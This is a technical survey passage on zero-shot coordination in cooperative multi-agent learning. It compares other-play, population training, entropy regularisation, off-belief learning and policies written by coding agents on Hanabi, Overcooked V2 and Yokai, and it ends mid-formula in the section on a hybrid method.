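Other-play also needs a list of the task's symmetries. For Hanabi, a person can write this list in one line, but finding the symmetries of a Dec-POMDP is in general as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are identical apart from the names of their nodes. The graph would have to represent the whole task, and a realistic task may have too many states to list.

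Other-play may also fail when its list of symmetries is complete. The version of the cat-or-dog game with 11 points for a correct "dog" has no symmetries to average over, so other-play reduces to self-play and the two codes are still incompatible.

Muglich and colleagues' expected return symmetries address both difficulties. These are relabellings of actions and observations that turn every optimal policy into another optimal policy, even if they change the transitions or rewards. In this version of the game, exchanging "on" and "off" qualifies, because both codes return 10.505. Under other-play with this larger set of symmetries, an agent using either code is paired half the time with a partner using the opposite one, so the team earns 10.505 or −9.995, an average of about 0.26. Revealing the pet earns 5.5, so other-play selects it, and Muglich and colleagues' agents learned to do this.

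The definition has to cover policies that try every action at least occasionally. Otherwise, a relabelling could keep both codes optimal but make Bob misname the pet when Alice reveals it. That error wouldn't lower the return of either code, because under both codes Alice only signals and never reveals the pet.

To find the symmetries, each designer trains several self-play policies and freezes them. A learning algorithm then adjusts a relabelling to maximize the return of the relabelled policies. In another version, the algorithm looks for a relabelling that makes one policy compatible with another. The designer keeps the relabellings that best preserve the return and uses them to train a new policy on the other-play objective. This takes many more training runs than ordinary other-play, but nobody has to specify the symmetries in advance.

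In Hanabi, 11 learned symmetries raised the cross-play score of independent PPO to 21.64, compared with 8.61 for the 120 colour permutations. The self-play score was 23.74. Each average came from only five agents, but a 13-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result in Overcooked V2's Grounded Coordination Simple kitchen is much less convincing. Cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, while self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81, so the gap between them shrank mainly because the agents got worse at working with their own partners. Gessler and colleagues' ten self-play runs averaged −55 in cross-play in the same kitchen, which shows that two sets of baseline runs can differ by far more than the 9 points gained here.

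Expected return symmetries also do not solve the two-stage lever game, because no relabelling turns "repeat" into "switch". Adding a third lever removes the tie between them. Players who matched in the first stage can repeat, because switching would leave them two levers to choose from. If they did not match, they can both pull the lever that neither has pulled.

### Training against a population

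Population training drops symmetries altogether. A designer collects a pool P of partner policies, freezes them, and trains one agent to maximise

the average of J(π₁, π′₂) over the partners π′ in P.

The result is a best response to the pool. In the lever game, a best response to self-play agents never pulls the 0.9 lever, although two careful strangers could agree on it. A real pool also has accidental imbalances. If 32 partners each pull one of the nine 1-point levers, at least four must pull the same one, and the best response is to pull the most popular lever. Another laboratory's pool would probably favour a different lever.

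The method is more useful when the agent has time to learn about its partner. If an agent with memory plays 20 rounds with a partner that always pulls the same lever, it can try the nine levers in turn until one matches. It misses four times on average and scores about 16, whereas guessing at random every time would score about 2.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a widely used version, Fictitious Co-Play, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained 32 Overcooked agents by self-play, with different seeds. From each run they kept three checkpoints, or saved versions of the agent: one from before training, one that earned half the final reward, and the finished agent. They then trained a new agent, which had a memory, to play with all 96. The different seeds were meant to produce partners with different conventions, and the checkpoints were meant to vary their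 skill.

The checkpoints mattered more. The table gives average deliveries per episode over five kitchens.

| Partner | With all checkpoints | With finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human-proxy bot | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

When trained with checkpoints from only four runs, the agent still made 8.4 deliveries with the human-proxy bot, compared with 4.7 after training with 32 finished partners. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 added only 0.2 deliveries. If clashing conventions had been the main obstacle, adding runs should have helped more than adding half-trained partners did. These results fit Gessler and colleagues' finding that failures in the original kitchens came mostly from unfamiliar situations, which half-trained partners often create.

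Strouse and colleagues also tested their agents with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute episodes. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had trained together, or an agent trained with an imitation of human players. People also preferred it to all three, though only narrowly to the agent trained with the imitation. One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got stuck until the person moved.

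This success did not carry over to Overcooked V2. The table shows the results that Chirra and colleagues reprint. In the table, self-play means that an agent plays with the partner from its own training run.

| Kitchen | Other-play: self-play | Other-play: cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play: self-play | Fictitious Co-Play: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 149 | 47 | 22 | 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 162 | 62 | 45 | 13 |
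| Grounded Coordination Simple | 122 | 4 | 64 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 121 | −9 | 86 | 6 |
| Test-time Simple | 121 | −3 | 35 | 6 |
| Test-time Wide | 175 | −11 | 95 | 23 |

Fictitious Co-Play never fell below zero on average, but it did poorly at the task even with its own partner. Population training had also failed to produce high cross-play scores in Hanabi, where Hu and colleagues tried it before settling on other-play.

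### Partners who want something else

All the partners in a Fictitious Co-Play pool are trained to maximise the game's reward, but people may not be trying to maximise it. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a kitchen that accepts both onion soup and tomato soup. The tomatoes are further away, so every partner in the pool learned to cook onions. The final agent then added onions to a pot that its partner was filling with tomatoes, even though mixed soups earn nothing.

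Yu and colleagues' remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives each training partner a private reward, which is a randomly weighted sum of event counts, such as how often a tomato is picked up or a soup is delivered. The partner maximises its private reward while its teammate maximises the game's reward. They keep the partners whose behaviour differs most, add an equal number trained on the ordinary reward, and train the final agent with the resulting pool of 36 partners.

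With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes into pots, the final agent scored 277.9, while Fictitious Co-Play scored 15.6. The script was not in the training pool, but the private rewards produce partners like it, so the test favoured the new method. The results with 60 human volunteers are more informative. When people cooked onions, the two methods scored about the same (340 and 344). In a kitchen with three pots, the new method scored 383 and Fictitious Co-Play 317, largely because the other agents neglected the middle pot. Yu and colleagues report that almost all participants in the tomato kitchen considered the new agent the best partner.

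Yu and colleagues also prove that some distribution of private rewards yields an agent that does almost as well as possible with people, provided that people do not adapt. A designer cannot tell from the theorem which rewards to use. Its proof relies on a lemma that for any fixed way of playing, some private reward makes it a best response. A reward of zero for everything satisfies the lemma, since all behaviour is then equally good. In practice, they had to choose the events from their knowledge of the game.

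### Partners who can adapt

An agent trained only with fixed partners learns to follow their conventions. Two such agents may never settle on a convention, like the lever players who each copy the other's last choice. An agent that always follows will also accept a poor convention from a partner who could easily have followed a better one.

Sriraman and colleagues designed ConventionPlay for this situation. Training has three levels:

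1. Self-play produces partners that each follow one convention. An algorithm sorts them into conventions by their cross-play scores.
2. Each of a second set of partners trains with a random selection of conventions, more than one but never all. These partners can adapt, within limits.
3. The final agent trains with partners from both sets.

Because the final agent can't tell at first which kind of partner it has, it learns to try a valuable convention for a few steps and give way if the partner does not respond. With a partner committed to the worst convention in a matrix game, ConventionPlay kept trying for three to six steps, while most other methods gave way after one to three.

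The table compares it with Fictitious Co-Play in tasks where every convention has a different value. The scores are percentages on a normalised scale. In the matrix game, players choose matching actions 20 times. In the rendezvous, they meet at one of six landmarks. In the relay, they build an object using one of five sequences of steps.

| Task | Fixed partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptive partners: Fictitious Co-Play | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay |
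|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Rendezvous | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Relay | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

Sriraman and colleagues summarise their results as a gain of 10–50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0–5% with fixed ones, but the loss was sometimes larger. In a relay where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners, while the best competing method scored 81.3. When all conventions are equally good, there is less to gain from leading.

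The adaptive partners in the table came from the same procedure that produced ConventionPlay's training partners, which gives it an advantage. But it also did better than the other methods when paired with hand-written adaptive partners. Sriraman and colleagues did not test it with people, and all their tasks have a small number of clearly separate conventions.

### Which population?

Every one of these methods maximises the return with partners that the designer has chosen. How much this helps with real partners depends on how similar the two groups are. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible expected return, and let d be the share of the pool that one would have to replace to match the real partners. For any agent, the average return with the pool and the average return with real partners differ by at most R × d. The best response to the pool therefore falls short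 of the best response to the real partners by at most

2 × R × d.

The guarantee is useful if the pool is close to the real partners, but it is empty if the two have nothing in common, because d is then 1. In the lever game, for example, a best response to self-play agents earns 0 with partners who all pull the 0.9 lever, although pulling that lever too would have earned 0.9. The bound can also be too pessimistic, because two partners count as different even if they act almost alike.

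Nobody knows d for human partners. Chirra and colleagues object that it is unclear how to build a pool that covers the partners an agent will meet. Strouse and colleagues concede that researchers' biases may influence the choice of partners, and that complex games may need an unrealistically large pool.

One response is to deliberately make the pool of partners more varied. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to score badly with one another, while guarding against partners that do so by sabotage. In its study, people playing Overcooked followed several different conventions. The convention that plain self-play had found was suitable in only half of the situations where conventions mattered. A varied pool may still lack the conventions people use, or contain them in the wrong proportions.

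Human data could correct the proportions, but a model that imitates people, like the one in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, can be too narrow. Yu and colleagues found that imitations in Overcooked reproduced only a small part of the range of human play. Strouse and colleagues trained their imitation on half of five recorded games per kitchen, and it proved a worse training partner than their pool. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model on simulated agents, then on a small amount of human play, so that it can generate many different partners.

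Human partners also change in response to the agent. Yu and colleagues point out that people who want a high score may adapt to the AI's strategy. The right distribution of partners then depends on the agent still in training, and a pool of frozen policies cannot represent that dependence.

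## Making self-play runs converge to compatible policies

Other-play and population training change the partners an agent meets in training. A designer can instead keep the same partners and change the learning rule so that every run reaches the same joint policy, regardless of seed. Agents from different runs then cooperate as well as agents trained together. Entropy regularisation does this by keeping agents' actions too random during training for them to settle on conventions that only their partners understand. Off-belief learning makes agents interpret a partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them.

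### Rewarding randomness

The entropy of a local policy measures how random its choice is in a given local history h:

Ent(π(· | h)) = −Σ π(a | h) × log π(a | h), summed over the actions a.

The entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for Alice's four actions in the cat-or-dog game is log 4, or about 1.39.

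Policy gradient methods often add a small entropy bonus so that agents keep exploring. The entropy coefficient, α, sets its weight, and the parameters then follow

∇J(π) + α × E[ Σ γᵗ × ∇Ent(πᵢ(· | hᵢ)) ], summed over all agents i and steps t.

Forkel and colleagues prove what happens when α is large. Their theorem covers policies in table form, with a separate adjustable number θ(a | h) for every action in every local history. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by making π(a | h) proportional to exp(θ(a | h)). For every Dec-POMDP there is a finite threshold, and if α is above it, three things hold:

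- Training has exactly one resting point, a joint policy at which the update is zero.
- Training reaches this policy from any starting point.
- The policy respects every symmetry of the task.

Dividing the update by α shows why. As α grows, the return contributes less, and in the limit only the entropy term remains. Under that term alone, every policy moves towards a single resting point, where all actions are equally likely. A small enough contribution from the return shifts this point slightly but does not create a second one. The resting point is symmetric because it is unique. Neither the return nor the entropy depends on labels, so relabelling a resting point also gives a resting point. If there is only one, relabelling must leave it unchanged.

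Once training settles, π(a | h) is proportional to exp(Q(a | h)/α), where Q is the agent's expected return after action a, given how everyone else plays. If α is small, a slight bias in Alice's signals changes Bob's choices a lot, which in turn strengthens Alice's bias. The bias fades if α is large, because each player responds only weakly to the other.

In the three-action game, actions 1 and 2 pay 2 for a match and −2 for a mismatch, while action 3 always pays 1. Let x be the total probability that each player gives to actions 1 and 2, and suppose both players make action 1 more likely than action 2 by a small amount u. This raises the return by 2u² and lowers the entropy bonus by about αu²/x, so the difference grows if α is below 2x and shrinks if α is above it. Solving for x as well puts the turning point at roughly α = 1.1, where each player takes the safe action about 45% of the time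 and each of the others about 27%.

Such random players earn only about 0.7 together. Forkel and colleagues therefore make the policy greedy after training, so each agent always takes its most probable action. This action also has the highest Q, by the formula for the resting point. In the three-action game, both players then choose the safe action and earn 1.

The update above rewards agents for acting randomly in the histories they reach, but not for reaching histories with more room for randomness. The widely used maximum-entropy objective rewards both, because it adds the total entropy to the return. Forkel and colleagues give an example where adding the total entropy encourages players to break the symmetry. Players who earn 2 in the three-action game go on to a second round with ten actions that have no effect. Each player can collect an entropy bonus of up to α × log 10 there, so a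 larger α gives them more reason to agree on action 1 or action 2.

An earlier version of the paper also claimed that training converges with finite steps and gradients estimated from samples. Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim, although they still believe it is true. The current theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also does not cover neural networks, so the evidence for using the method in large games is experimental.

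### When the shared policy is a poor one

Two policies can both respect every symmetry and still earn different returns. In the cat-or-dog game with a penalty of 3 for revealing, coefficients between 8.1 and 8.5 led Forkel and colleagues' agents to the best symmetric policy, in which Alice reveals the pet. The formula for the resting point explains the earlier result that Alice bails out when the penalty is 8. At α = 8.3, a Bob who sees the pet names it correctly 70% of the time, bails out 24% of the time and names the wrong pet 6% of the time, so his reply is worth 6.6 on average. Revealing is therefore worth 3.6 with a penalty of 3 and −1.4 with a penalty of 8, while bailing out is worth 1. Making Bob greedy after training doesn't help when the penalty is 8, because Alice has already learned to avoid revealing.

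In another of their examples, two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 3 if they match on the first or the second, 2 if they match on the third, and nothing otherwise. Against a partner who plays almost at random, the first two actions are worth about 1 each and the third about 0.67. Training therefore reinforces the first two equally, and greedy players who break the tie at random earn 1.5 on average. They could have earned 2 by always choosing the third action, which also respects the symmetry between the first two.

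The same problem occurs in the lever game. When the partner's choice is nearly random, a 1-point lever is worth slightly more than the 0.9 lever, so high-entropy training spreads the players over the nine 1-point levers, where they earn 1/9 on average. Other-play finds the 0.9 lever because it scores the joint result of two players who choose deliberately, rather than scoring each action against a partner who is still random.

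### High entropy in Hanabi and Yokai

Forkel and colleagues compared independent PPO agents trained on Hanabi with a low coefficient (0.01) and with a higher one (0.05 for two to four players, 0.08 for five). All scores are for greedy agents.

| Players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy: self-play | High entropy: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
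| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With four or five players, changing one number raised cross-play scores from almost nothing to more than 21, while self-play scores fell by less than a point. A network that processes public and private information separately did even better with five players, scoring 23.73 in self-play and 23.59 in cross-play. When Chirra and colleagues retested the two-player agents, they scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 when paired across seeds.

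In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with different coefficients were almost perfectly compatible if both coefficients were high and close together, so two laboratories would not need to agree on the exact value. They would also have to agree on whether their networks have memory, since networks without memory needed a much higher coefficient than networks with it.

The gap was harder to close in nine-card Yokai, where agents trained with the larger bonus still scored 7.5 in self-play but 4.1 across seeds. Forkel and colleagues closed it by raising the coefficient further, but only at values so high that the agents could no longer learn the game effectively. As in the cat-or-dog game with a large penalty for the reveal, the randomness needed to prevent private codes also made partners too unreliable to coordinate with.

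### Reading past actions as if someone else had taken them

Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning to remove private codes without making agents unreliable. The method starts from a reference policy, π₀, which everyone knows, and computes a new policy, π₁. In each local history, it works out the agent's action probabilities as follows:

1. Work out how likely each complete history is, given what the agent has seen, on the assumption that all players have followed π₀ so far.
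2. For each available action, calculate the expected future reward on the assumption that all players follow π₁ from now on. Average over the histories from step 1 to get Q(a | h).
3. Make the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q(a | h)/T), where T is a small positive number called the temperature.

The agent's belief about the future is correct, but its belief about the past is false by design, because its partner has been following π₁.

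In the cat-or-dog game, let π₀ choose every action at random. A random Alice signals "on" as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from a signal. Guessing is then worth 0 on average and bailing out is worth 1, so he bails out. If Alice reveals the pet, he can name it correctly even though she revealed it at random. Alice can predict both responses, so she expects 1 from signalling or bailing out and 7 from revealing, and she reveals the pet. In Hu and colleagues' version, where revealing subtracts 5 from the return, all ten independent runs learned this policy and scored 5 both with their own partners and with partners from other runs.

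The result depends on treating the past and the future differently. Hu and colleagues compared off-belief learning with a cognitive hierarchy, in which each level is a best response to partners from lower levels. A first-level Alice expects Bob to answer at random even after he sees the pet, so revealing it would be a waste and she bails out. At higher levels, the agents adopted arbitrary codes and never learned to reveal the pet.

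### Why off-belief learning has only one answer

In ordinary self-play, Alice's best signal and Bob's best reply depend on each other, and both codes satisfy this circular requirement. Off-belief learning removes this circularity because Bob's interpretation depends on the fixed policy π₀.

Hu and colleagues prove uniqueness by working backwards from the end of the episode. At the last move, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on beliefs derived from π₀, so each action has only one possible value. The temperature rule turns these values into a single set of probabilities, with equal probabilities for equal values. At the move before, the values also depend on the policy at the last move, which is already fixed. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first. The proof holds for any positive temperature, whereas entropy regularisation guarantees uniqueness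 only above its threshold.

The proof requires that players take turns. If they act simultaneously, neither has a past action to interpret, and in a game with one step the method is identical to self-play. Designers can turn simultaneous moves into sequential ones by hiding the first move from the second player, although the order may affect the result.

In the lever game, this repair gives a unique but bad joint policy. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, which makes each 1-point lever slightly better than the 0.9 lever. As the temperature goes to zero, the second player picks one of the nine 1-point levers at random. The first player foresees this and does the same, so they earn 1/9 on average, as high-entropy agents do.

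### Building conventions level by level

A policy that interprets actions as if they were random is called grounded, because it relies only on facts. In Hanabi, a grounded player takes every hint literally but can still give useful ones, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts. Hu and colleagues' grounded agents scored 20.92 in self-play, and they knew both the colour and the number of more than 60% of the cards they played.

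The next level uses π₁ as its reference policy. Its agents assume that past actions came from a partner who shares useful facts and plays good cards when possible. If that partner passes up a move that looks good, they infer that the partner saw a reason not to make it. Each further level interprets actions as if they came from the level below, so conventions return, but they arise from a fixed procedure instead of chance events in one training run.

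Hu and colleagues also prove that moving up a level cannot lower the expected return by more than H × T/e, where H is the number of steps in the episode, T is the temperature, and e is about 2.718. Any loss is therefore negligible when the temperature is near zero. If the policy stops changing from one level to the next, it is nearly an equilibrium, even for play that begins mid-episode.

The table shows their results in two-player Hanabi. Rank Bot and Color Bot are trained agents that recommend cards mainly through number hints and colour hints, respectively. Clone Bot imitates people who played on a website.

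| Method | Self-play | Other seeds | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
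| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Other-play's high score with Rank Bot means little, because Rank Bot is one of the other-play agents. From level 2 to level 4, the off-belief agents scored higher with Color Bot and slightly lower with Rank Bot. This fits the later finding that these agents treat a card that has just received a colour hint as playable.

K-level reasoning, a form of cognitive hierarchy in which each level responds to the one directly below, had done poorly in Hanabi even in self-play. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained all levels at the same time and obtained competitive scores when they paired agents from different training seeds and when they paired agents with a bot that imitates people. Like off-belief learning, this approach does not need a list of the task's symmetries.

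### The need for a simulator

In a tiny game, a program can compute the beliefs and values exactly. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues first train the belief model to predict hidden cards, using games played by the reference policy. During the agent's training, the agent chooses an action in the real game. The program then draws a possible hand from the belief model, builds an imaginary game with that hand, takes the same action in it and simulates the partner's reply. The agent learns from the rewards in the imaginary game, while the real game continues separately.

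This requires a simulator that can start from any invented state, which a physical robot or a live service does not provide. Having the reference policy play real games up to some point before the new policy takes over would be simpler, but it would waste most of the games because random play rarely reaches the situations that matter to a good player. Giving ordinary self-play agents the grounded beliefs as an extra input would not work, because they could still attach private meanings to actions.

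Training the levels one after another is also slow. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours per seed for six levels in two-player Hanabi, compared with more than 40 hours for high-entropy PPO. In nine-card Yokai, level 4 scored 4.5 in self-play and 2.8 when paired across seeds, both lower than with high-entropy training.

Even the uniqueness is only approximate in practice. In the cat-or-dog game, Hu and colleagues' runs began to diverge at higher levels, which they attribute to noise in situations that the lower level rarely reaches. A first-level Alice almost never signals, so a few accidental signals can make "on" look like a sign of a cat. With their payoffs, Bob needs to be only 52.5% sure of the animal before guessing beats bailing out.

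### Agreement between seeds and agreement with people

Hu and colleagues concluded that off-belief learning validated the "ZSC hypothesis", the idea that progress in zero-shot coordination carries over to play with people. Their table contains evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. Other-play scored higher across seeds than level 1 of off-belief learning (21.77 against 20.85), but much lower with Clone Bot (8.55 against 13.56).

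In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues published a sharper comparison in two-player Hanabi. They paired the four plain self-play agents described earlier, and four agents of each of three other kinds, with the same human-proxy bots and Will-Hanabi. Numbers after ± are standard errors.

| Method | Self-play | Other seeds | Human-proxy bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 ± 1.54 | 3.96 ± 0.48 |
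| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 ± 0.09 | 4.41 ± 0.08 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 ± 0.16 | 5.19 ± 0.04 |
| Off-belief learning with PPO, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 ± 0.15 | 5.56 ± 0.13 |

High entropy raised the score between agents trained from different seeds by almost nine points, but the score with human-proxy bots was two points lower than under plain self-play. That drop is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Even allowing for that uncertainty, most of the nine-point gain did not carry over to the bots.

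High entropy did make runs more alike in how well they suited the human-proxy bots. With four agents per method, the standard errors imply that plain self-play agents typically differed by about three points on this measure, and high-entropy agents by about 0.2. But the high-entropy agents were no more compatible with human play than the average self-play run. The method gives no reason to expect more, because it selects a policy by how well actions do with very random partners, and people did not arrive at their Hanabi conventions that way.

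The two off-belief agents support the same conclusion. The level 6 agent had a higher cross-play score between seeds than the level 4 agent, but scored almost five points less with the human-proxy bots. The agents also differ in their learning algorithm, so this comparison can't show whether the higher level caused the drop. In three-player Hanabi, Hu and colleagues' agents did best with Clone Bot at level 2, which suggests that training at higher levels can move agents away from human play. Whatever the cause, an engineer who used cross-play between seeds to choose between the level 4 and level 6 agents would have picked the one less suited to playing with people.

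Uniqueness is therefore a poor proxy for compatibility with humans, but it is still worth pursuing when the partners are agents from other laboratories that use the same method, as with the self-driving cars that motivated zero-shot coordination. Those agents need separate training runs to agree, and in Hanabi, high entropy achieves this with a change to one setting.

A method is also easier to test if all its runs produce nearly the same policy, because one careful trial with people then applies to all of them. If runs differ by three points with the same human-like partners, a good result for one agent is weak evidence about the next, and the developer has to repeat the trial after every retraining. With a consistent policy, the developer can also write down its conventions and teach them to users, as the Hanabi community does with its own.

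The best argument for making runs converge is that designers can then choose the convention deliberately. The random seed determines the convention in ordinary self-play, whereas the reference policy determines it in off-belief learning, and that policy need not be random. Designers can also steer high-entropy training. When Chirra and colleagues added a term that pulled policies towards a program following human conventions, the score with human-proxy bots rose from 11.64 to as much as 21.75, while the score between policies from different seeds stayed near 24.

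## Language models as authors of cooperative policies

In ordinary self-play, the team's return is both the training feedback and the objective. Either could cause agents to develop private conventions. Separating their effects requires keeping the self-play feedback and changing only the objective. A language model makes this possible because it can follow a written instruction to aim at something other than the score it receives.

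Chirra and colleagues ran this experiment with coding agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them write files, run programs and read the results. The agent writes a program containing a local policy for each player, and the program then plays the game without further input from the model.

### Six isolated runs

Each model wrote six policies per task, one per run, with the runs taking the place of training seeds. Each run lasted at most two hours and had no access to the other runs' work or scores. Within a run, the model could submit a program, receive its self-play score, and revise and resubmit it, then keep the version it judged best. The prompts had the same content but different wording in each run, so that policies could not agree merely because their prompts were identical.

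The agents were prompted to maximise their policies' expected return with partners written independently in other runs. The prompt described the self-play return as a check on competence and warned against private conventions that work only when both players follow the same policy. The agents could not measure their return with these partners, so the researchers measured it afterwards by pairing policies from different runs for 1,024 games per pairing.

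### Overcooked V2 and Yokai

The table shows the results for the two strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The second column gives the highest cross-play score in that kitchen among six methods for training neural networks.

| Kitchen | Best trained networks: cross-play | GPT-6 Astra: self-play | GPT-6 Astra: cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1: self-play | Claude Fable 5.1: cross-play |
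|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 198 | 191 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 213 | 211 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 138 | 137 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 152 | 150 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-time Simple | 7 | 161 | 155 | 174 | 172 |
| Test-time Wide | 23 | 214 | 177 | 231 | 218 |

The improvement is largest in the two "Test-time" kitchens, where the programs contain explicit procedures for establishing a convention during the episode. In one program by Claude Fable 5.1, the cook considers 17 possible meanings of its partner's position and direction, including no meaning at all, and revises their probabilities around each delivery. In one by GPT-6 Astra, the sender records which ingredient the cook adds after each signal and reuses the signals that worked. In the "Grounded" kitchens, the informed player can press a button that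 displays the recipe, which loses 5 points but, like revealing the pet, requires no agreed signaling code.

In nine-card Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 7.5 in self-play and 7.3 when paired across runs, while the best trained networks reached 4.8 when paired across seeds. When the players had to remember the cards themselves, Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 6.9 across runs, while pairs of people averaged 5.7. With 16 cards, both models' policies reached 8.0, compared with 0.0 for independent PPO.

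Policies by different models also worked together, and in the tested versions of both games these pairs beat the trained networks' best cross-play score. Some pairs, however, did worse together than each policy did with itself. The best pair was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which come from rival companies. Weaker models did much worse. In Test-time Simple, policies by GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54 in self-play and 8 when paired across runs.

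### The same feedback with two objectives

These scores alone do not show what the instruction contributed, since the models might have written compatible policies whatever they were asked for. Chirra and colleagues therefore repeated the Overcooked V2 runs with the same model, software and budget, but instructed the agent to maximise only the expected self-play return. They also measured every policy the agent had proposed and selected the one with the highest self-play score, rather than letting the agent choose its final policy.

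The official feedback estimates the self-play return in both cases, so an agent with the cross-play instruction has to predict for itself what the other runs will write. In the cat-or-dog game with a penalty of 3, a signalling code would score 10 and revealing the pet would score 7. The agent should keep the policy that reveals the pet, because it can work out that another run might choose the opposite code.

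Under the self-play instruction, more capable models reached higher self-play scores, and the gap between self-play and cross-play grew. Under the cross-play instruction, more capable models reached higher cross-play scores, and the gap tended to shrink. Averaged over the six kitchens, GPT-5.6 Luna's policies scored 26% lower when paired across runs than in self-play, while those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 5% lower. The ability that helps a model find a good private convention for self-play also helps it avoid relying on one when its policy must work with strangers.

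The gap under the self-play instruction may grow partly because a policy that can barely cook scores few points in self-play, which limits how far its score can fall in cross-play. But weaker models could also write policies that scored higher in self-play than stronger models' policies did in cross-play, so the low cross-play scores were not simply due to a failure to learn the task.

For runs given the cross-play instruction, Chirra and colleagues compared the scores of the first program submitted, before any self-play feedback, and the final one. Average cross-play scores rose in all 30 combinations of model and task. In Test-time Wide, GPT-6 Astra's first programs scored 176 in self-play and 36 across runs, and its final ones scored 214 and 177. The feedback seems mostly to have exposed mistakes. If it inevitably pushed policies towards private codes, revision should have widened the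 gap between self-play and cross-play scores, but here the gap narrowed.

This suggests that the objective is mostly responsible, but the instruction and the selection rule changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Also, choosing the candidate with the highest self-play score favours specialised policies even if the agent wrote them for other reasons.

The agents also had more feedback than the official score, because they could run their own tests, and some used these to imitate unfamiliar partners. In one run in Test-time Simple, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote several alternative partners and found that some could not read its two-marker signal. It added a rule that switches to another signal if the cook does nothing or adds the wrong ingredient. The official self-play score did not reveal such problems, as it was 180 both before and after the next round of changes. The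 agent had in effect built its own small population of partners. The experiment therefore shows that designers need not supply the partners, but it does not show that an agent can do without them.

A network that starts from random weights could not have done this, because it contains no information about what another designer might try. Its designers have to build that information into the partners or the learning rule.

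### Hanabi and the hybrid method

In Hanabi, the code policies scored below trained networks both in self-play and across runs. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write a program that tracks everything a long series of hints implies, whereas a network with memory can learn to do so over billions of steps. In some runs they gave the agents a written description of the first level of the H-group conventions, which the Will-Hanabi bot follows.

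| Policy | Self-play | Other runs | Human-proxy bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, written conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, GPT-6 Astra | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid, Claude Fable 5.1 | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

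High-entropy and off-belief agents score around 24 when paired across seeds but only 4 to 6 with Will-Hanabi. A written description of the conventions raised code policies' scores with Will-Hanabi close to 21.05, which is what Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's policies completed the finesse, a technique experienced players use, in 32% of the situations that allowed it when the model had the description, and never without it. The description made no clear difference with the human-proxy bots. Weaker models gained less from it. Claude Sonnet 5's score with Will-Hanabi rose from 6.02 to 12.79, but its self-play score fell from 16.80 to 11.47. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest, gained nothing with Will-Hanabi, and its self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54 when it had to turn the conventions into code.

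The hybrid method combines a code policy with a trained network. The network learns by self-play with a high entropy bonus, and its training minimises

self-play loss + λ × the average of −log π(a_code | h),

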